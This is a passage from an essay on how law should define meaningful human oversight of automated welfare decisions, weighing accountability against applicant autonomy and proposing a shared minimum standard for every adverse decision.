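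The two tests establish that it would be fair to question her, but a legislature still has to create the tribunal and decide its powers. The tests also don't cover the official who approved the payslip rule unless someone applies them to that official too. Sterz and colleagues say their definition is broad enough for such other roles.

The caseworker gains some autonomy too, since she now has the time and information to form her own view. But self-control here means only that she can decide and act, not that she acts on values she endorses. The requirement of fitting intentions can even work against this. A caseworker who thinks the benefit rules are cruel and would like to pay everyone has unfitting intentions, however carefully she has thought about them. Sterz and colleagues mention human autonomy and accountability as other possible objectives of oversight and see no inherent conflict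 with their proposal. They don't pursue the question further, and their test wasn't meant to settle it.

The applicant gains only a better chance of a correct decision. The caseworker could read his letter, find it unconvincing and refuse him without asking a question or giving a reason, and this would still count as good oversight under both tests.

If a caseworker passes a test of meaningful involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR. This makes some sense if the human is there only to prevent mistakes, but an applicant who wants to be heard needs that protection even when the caseworker is careful.

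### Vague standards and ticked boxes

Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues call this vagueness an essential feature, because someone overseeing a factory robot needs different knowledge and powers from someone checking university applications. The vagueness is reasonable in a definition but more worrying in a law that a welfare agency will interpret in its own favour.

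Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe how an auditor could turn the AI Act's rules into a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to trust the machine too much. Checklists require few resources, but an organisation can tick every box even if its overseer catches no errors. Without concrete standards, they argue, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could justify whatever they had done as the best option available.

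A checklist can also obscure the difference between accountability and autonomy. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes methods for checking compliance, and its single heading "Human Agency and Oversight" covers both whether operators can supervise the system and whether users can consent to AI or switch it off. In the welfare office, the "user" could be the caseworker. An auditor might then tick the box for consent because the caseworker can close the program, even though the applicant never had a choice.

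Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments on whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The agency could run such an experiment by planting files with wrong advice, but it would need a lot of them. If caseworkers catch 16 out of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%, but at 7.5 minutes each, those 200 files take 25 hours of staff time. The agency might have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff changed. A small agency might struggle to do this because it has fewer caseworkers to share the work than a large one.

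Testing with planted files therefore addresses much of the complaint about vagueness when it comes to errors. It does much less for autonomy, because a planted file needs a known right answer, and there is none for whether an applicant had a fair chance to influence the decision or whether the caseworker's standards are still her own.

### Starting from the purpose

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) thinks generic calls for human control fail because they don't say what the control is for. She distinguishes five common purposes and argues that each requires different institutions. The examples in the last column are not hers.

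| Purpose | Where the control belongs | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever evidence shows that it works best | A specialist who takes the files the software handles badly |
| Responsibility and accountability | Fairly flexible, if the assignment is clear | The official who approved the software |
| Morality and dignity | With a human who makes the final decision | A caseworker who decides every refusal |
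| Democratic engagement and consent | At least partly with the people affected | An applicant who can refuse automation or challenge the result |
| Institutional stability | Wherever people will see it | A caseworker's name at the bottom of the letter |

The fourth row matters most for the applicant. Davidovic counts the applicant's ability to understand, consent to or challenge a decision as a form of human control. A legislature that took this view would look for autonomy in what the applicant can do, as well as in the caseworker's working conditions.

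The purpose also determines what kind of explanation people need. Someone whose job is to prevent errors may only need to know when not to trust the software. Someone responsible for the result needs enough information to form a justified belief about it. The applicant needs to know what to challenge. A single explanation for all of them would probably tell the caseworker too little and the applicant too much.

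Davidovic separates responsibility from accountability, but her version of accountability requires rather little. She thinks it sometimes requires only that people know why the decision was A and not B, and that software such as LIME, which estimates what drove a model's output, might be enough. Such an estimate would help a tribunal as evidence, but somebody would still have to justify the decision.

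She also says that if the purpose is responsibility, even arbitrary assignments of control might be enough, as long as they are clear. This works for compensation, since the applicant mainly needs to know whom to sue, but blame is fair only if the person had real control.

### Can a stated purpose bind the agency?

A legislature can write a good purpose into a statute and still leave the agency free to do as it likes. Goldenfein gives a reason to expect this in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, arguing that organisations use oversight rules as a managerial tool to balance compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. He doubts all three of the usual rationales for oversight because, he says, studies consistently find that overseers don't improve a system's performance, can't subordinate automation to human agency, and are given responsibility they shouldn't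 have.

"Consistently" is too strong a word for performance, because the recruiters made an AI's recommendations fairer. But Goldenfein's main complaint is that people treat oversight as generic. He distinguishes three legal forms, in which the overseer is a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply chain input. The overseer's relationship to the organisation that controls the automation is different in each.

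In the welfare office, the caseworker who signs refusals is a final decision-maker. A technician who watches the software and can halt it would be a system operator, and a contractor's employee who marks letters as genuine or forged might be a supply chain input. If the legislature wants someone to be accountable for refusals, the contractor's employee is a poor choice, however skilled, because she doesn't know how the agency uses her work.

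Monitoring can also be a better safeguard than a human in the loop, which is usually ranked higher. Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a human in the loop, and the AI Act as calling for a human who can monitor and intervene. They note that real monitoring may provide better oversight than perfunctory approval. An agency that only wanted fewer mistakes might do well to have caseworkers investigate only suspicious files. That would be the wrong choice if the agency wanted every refused applicant to get an individual assessment.

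A stated purpose can't force managers to act in good faith, but it gives courts a standard for judging the agency. If the reviewer's purpose under the statute is to hear applicants, the agency can't defend itself by showing that its error rate is low. Stating the purpose also rules out some arrangements. Davidovic accepts that organisations sometimes want only the appearance of control, and leaves open whether this is a good reason. A legislature could hardly write this into a statute, because a caseworker would no longer reassure people if they knew she was there only to look reassuring.

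Legislatures usually have more than one purpose. Davidovic acknowledges this and recommends being explicit about the main ones. But if both accountability and autonomy matter, choosing a mechanism for each leads to separate sets of rules.

### Separate duties and rights

Under a divided standard, the agency would have duties that let outsiders hold it accountable, and the applicant would have rights he could use himself.

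The agency's duties can cover more than the caseworker. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, studied US policy on autonomous weapons and self-driving cars and found two dimensions of control. Direct control means that a person operates the system or can override it, on site or remotely. Indirect control is built into the design through testing, data recording and rules about how the system behaves. Each needs its own standards. For example, direct control requires qualified operators and a working override, while indirect control requires ways to measure and certify how the software performs. California combined the two by requiring companies that tested driverless cars to link the cars to remote operators.

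In a welfare office, indirect control could greatly strengthen direct control. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, includes the rule that the system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. If the agency adopted this rule and let the software grant applications automatically, the caseworker would no longer have to read the 42 files a day that come with advice to grant. She could spend her 450 minutes on the 18 proposed refusals, 25 minutes each, without the agency hiring anyone. The agency would have to find wrongful grants another way, such as by checking a sample.

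The agency's duties should also assume that its own people may fail. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through fixed terms of office and independent courts. Legal scholars have applied this idea to human oversight through six principles, and most of them translate easily to the welfare agency:

- Justification: it must show that its form of oversight works before relying on it.
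- Periodical mandates: it changes its outside auditors regularly, so that they don't go easy on it to keep the contract.
- Collective decisions: several people decide difficult cases.
- Limited powers: the office that sets the thresholds doesn't also judge complaints about them.
- Accountability before courts: applicants can appeal, and courts can review the agency's oversight.
- Transparency: it publishes how its overseers perform, and says so if they use AI themselves.

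The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after two years takes her knowledge of the software with her.

Collective decisions can reduce errors considerably. Suppose the software proposes 300 refusals, 30 of them wrong, and a caseworker catches 80% of the wrong refusals but mistakenly reverses 5% of the correct ones. Working alone, she leaves six wrongful refusals in place and reverses 13 or 14 correct ones. If three such caseworkers decide by majority, they catch 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the wrong refusals, so only about three remain, and they reverse only about two correct ones. This assumes that they make their mistakes independently, but all three will make the same mistake if the letter is missing from their screens.

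The applicant would have the right to receive reasons, contest the decision, and refuse automation. Using these rights should not burden him much. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) discusses a hypothetical welfare system and argues that applicants must be able to understand the main reasons for an adverse decision and correct errors without bearing too much of the burden. It also argues that institutions should limit the damage that errors do to people's livelihoods. For the man with the missing payslip, the agency could make provisional payments while someone reads his letter.

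An applicant may also need the evidence behind the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies disputes over government benefits by how much evidence people could obtain and whether they got a remedy. People had full access and succeeded in the disputes over Robodebt (Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts) and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. People who challenged Indiana's automated welfare system had no access and failed, but people in California got a remedy over fraud lockouts without access. These are well-known disputes, and a public inquiry may produce both the evidence and the remedy, so they can't show how much access helps an ordinary applicant.

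### Too many rules, and nobody in charge

Dividing the work may leave gaps. The auditor may assume that appeals will reveal unfair rules, while the appeals office corrects wrongful refusals one at a time without reporting them to anyone. The applicant may have to work out whether to complain to the agency, a data protection authority, an ombudsman or a court. Firlej and Taeihagh warn that a variety of standards without shared definitions may not reduce risks effectively.

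A government can also drop one part of a divided standard when that part becomes inconvenient. Firlej and Taeihagh found that the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons required both careful testing and a way for operators to step in, but let officials waive both for urgent military needs. After a waiver, only the legal review of the weapon remained. A welfare agency with a large backlog might similarly suspend hearings and point out that its audits were continuing.

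*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution by dividing oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and can redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Organisations must assign these tasks explicitly, and the paper provides a template for recording who does what.

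A legal standard could require a welfare agency's appeals office to report every reversed refusal to the staff who maintain the software. If five applicants who were refused over late payslips won their appeals, someone with the authority to change the payslip rule would have to do so or explain why not. Applicants who exercised their own right to appeal would then also help hold the agency accountable for its refusals of other people.

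Gaube and colleagues define oversight by how well it reduces harm, so in their framework people's complaints serve mainly as information for the overseers. The framework can connect the parts of a divided standard, but it can't replace applicants' rights. A legislature could also give applicants a single complaints office that would pass each case to the right body, and forbid agencies to suspend one half of the standard without the other.

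### A shared minimum

Some requirements serve both goals, and a legislature could combine them in a minimum standard for every adverse decision.

| Requirement | Why accountability needs it | Why autonomy needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has the authority to change the result | It is unfair to blame people who could do nothing | The applicant's arguments can make a difference |
| That person sees all the relevant evidence | She can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know | What the applicant sent reaches someone who can act on it |
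| She has enough time, and isn't punished for justified overrides | She had a fair chance to find the mistake | She can form her own judgement and act on it |
| The agency records specific reasons and gives them to the applicant | A tribunal can test them | He can understand the decision and plan around it |
| He can ask an independent body to correct the decision | Someone outside the agency can judge it | He can contest it |

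The caseworker's present job fails the second requirement and probably the third. If it met the first three, it would pass the main parts of the tests proposed by Wagner and by Sterz and colleagues. The last two requirements add what those tests leave out for the applicant.

The legislature should treat this standard as a minimum. If the agency falls below it, the law could treat the refusal as fully automated, as Wagner proposes. If the agency meets it, the applicant should still have a right to reasons and a review. Otherwise the agency could again use a good caseworker as a reason not to listen to him.

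Other requirements can't be merged, because meeting one doesn't help meet the other and may even make it harder. The applicant's right to choose between a person and the software serves autonomy, but using it doesn't release the agency from answering for the software's mistakes. Penalties and compensation serve accountability and give him no say in the decision. Detailed logs of the caseworker's day help a tribunal but restrict the caseworker. No test of her position can give the public control over who qualifies for the benefit. That control has to come from the legislature, which can require that changes to the criteria get its approval.

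Even the minimum leaves the agency with a choice about how to use its staff. If three caseworkers each review 18 proposed refusals a day, they have 25 minutes for each applicant, enough to phone him and ask about the payslip. If all three review all 54 and vote, each has just over eight minutes per file. They may make fewer mistakes if they can still read each file properly, but probably none of them will speak to the applicant. After a wrongful refusal, each can also say that the others agreed.
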